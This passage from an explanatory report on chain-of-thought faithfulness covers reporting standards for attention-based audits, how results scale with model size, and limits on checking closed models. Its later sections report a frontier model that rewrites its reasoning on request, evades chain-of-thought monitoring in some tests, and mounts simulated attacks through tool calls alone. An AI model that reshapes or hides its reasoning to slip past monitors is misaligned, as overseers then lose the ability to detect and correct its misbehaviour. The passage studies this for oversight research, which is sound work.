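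The audit supports the claim that this answer depends on the written totals. It also moderately supports the claim that the square-root step describes what the model does. It doesn't test whether the model got 10,201 by squaring the legs, and it covers only one question, so it can't show how the model handles other triangles.

### What a report should state

Many of the disagreements between published results come from choices that papers don't report clearly. A usable report includes at least the following:

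- The exact model and version, the chat template, the sampling settings and the number of questions.
- The token spans for the question, reasoning, markers and answer, and which answer positions supply the attention rows.
- The layers and heads measured, how the researcher chose them, and whether the same transcripts served for both selection and testing.
- The baselines for attention, the treatment of sinks, and whether averaging came before or after rescaling.
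- Every alteration made, its control, the size of the effect, and separate counts of unchanged, changed and incoherent answers.
- The claim tested (reading, dependence or faithfulness) and the result that would have counted against it.

Like the CMI, a normalised score such as NLDD should be reported with the raw effect. For hint tests, the report should also include the judge's instructions and the number of cases where the hint changed the answer.

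### Larger and closed models

Most of the internal evidence comes from open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer, with exceptions such as the filler experiments on DeepSeek V3 and the probes on DeepSeek-R1. Behavioural tests have covered larger models. Zhao and colleagues scored steps in models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a model that size take up 2.2 terabytes, and storing activations takes additional space.

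Results from small models may not carry over to larger ones, because the effect of size has varied between studies. On seven of the eight tasks that Lanham and colleagues tested, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. Zhao and colleagues found that larger models generally had fewer decorative steps. Young found almost no relationship between the number of parameters a model uses per token and how often it disclosed hints. These studies measured different things on different tasks, so their findings don't contradict one another, but they don't provide a rule for extrapolating from an 8-billion-parameter model to a frontier one.

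Outsiders can't run internal checks on closed models, and developers' own findings make that a growing problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on monitorability under ordinary and adversarial conditions. Monitorability here means how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves, according to a passage quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. The card also reports that Astra's monitorability is significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths, in a passage quoted by The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

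OpenAI also measured how well Astra could change its reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, the model followed such instructions 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning tokens, only calls to software tools. Attention-based checks can't be used in such cases because there is no chain of thought to read, so a researcher would have to examine the activations behind the tool calls.

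A model that can rephrase its reasoning on request might still need the results that reasoning contains. The consistent alterations and patches described above would test whether it does. Although Astra was less monitorable, OpenAI reports that it was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall.

The trend seems to have continued. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026. According to a summary quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

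A reported change in architecture could make text-based monitoring even harder. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times before writing a token. Looping lets a model carry out more dependent steps without writing anything down, which weakens the main reason to expect that models need their chain of thought for hard problems. The safety researchers Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. Attention-based checks on such a model would require recording a separate set of attention weights for every pass.

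Financial Express also reports that OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring, which looks for warning signs in a model's internal vectors. This could detect a harmful plan even if the model didn't write it down, but it wouldn't by itself show whether an answer used the written reasoning. It is unclear whether OpenAI or any other developer runs attention-based checks on its frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Astra's monitorability, and a similar external evaluation could in principle include internal checks without making the weights public.
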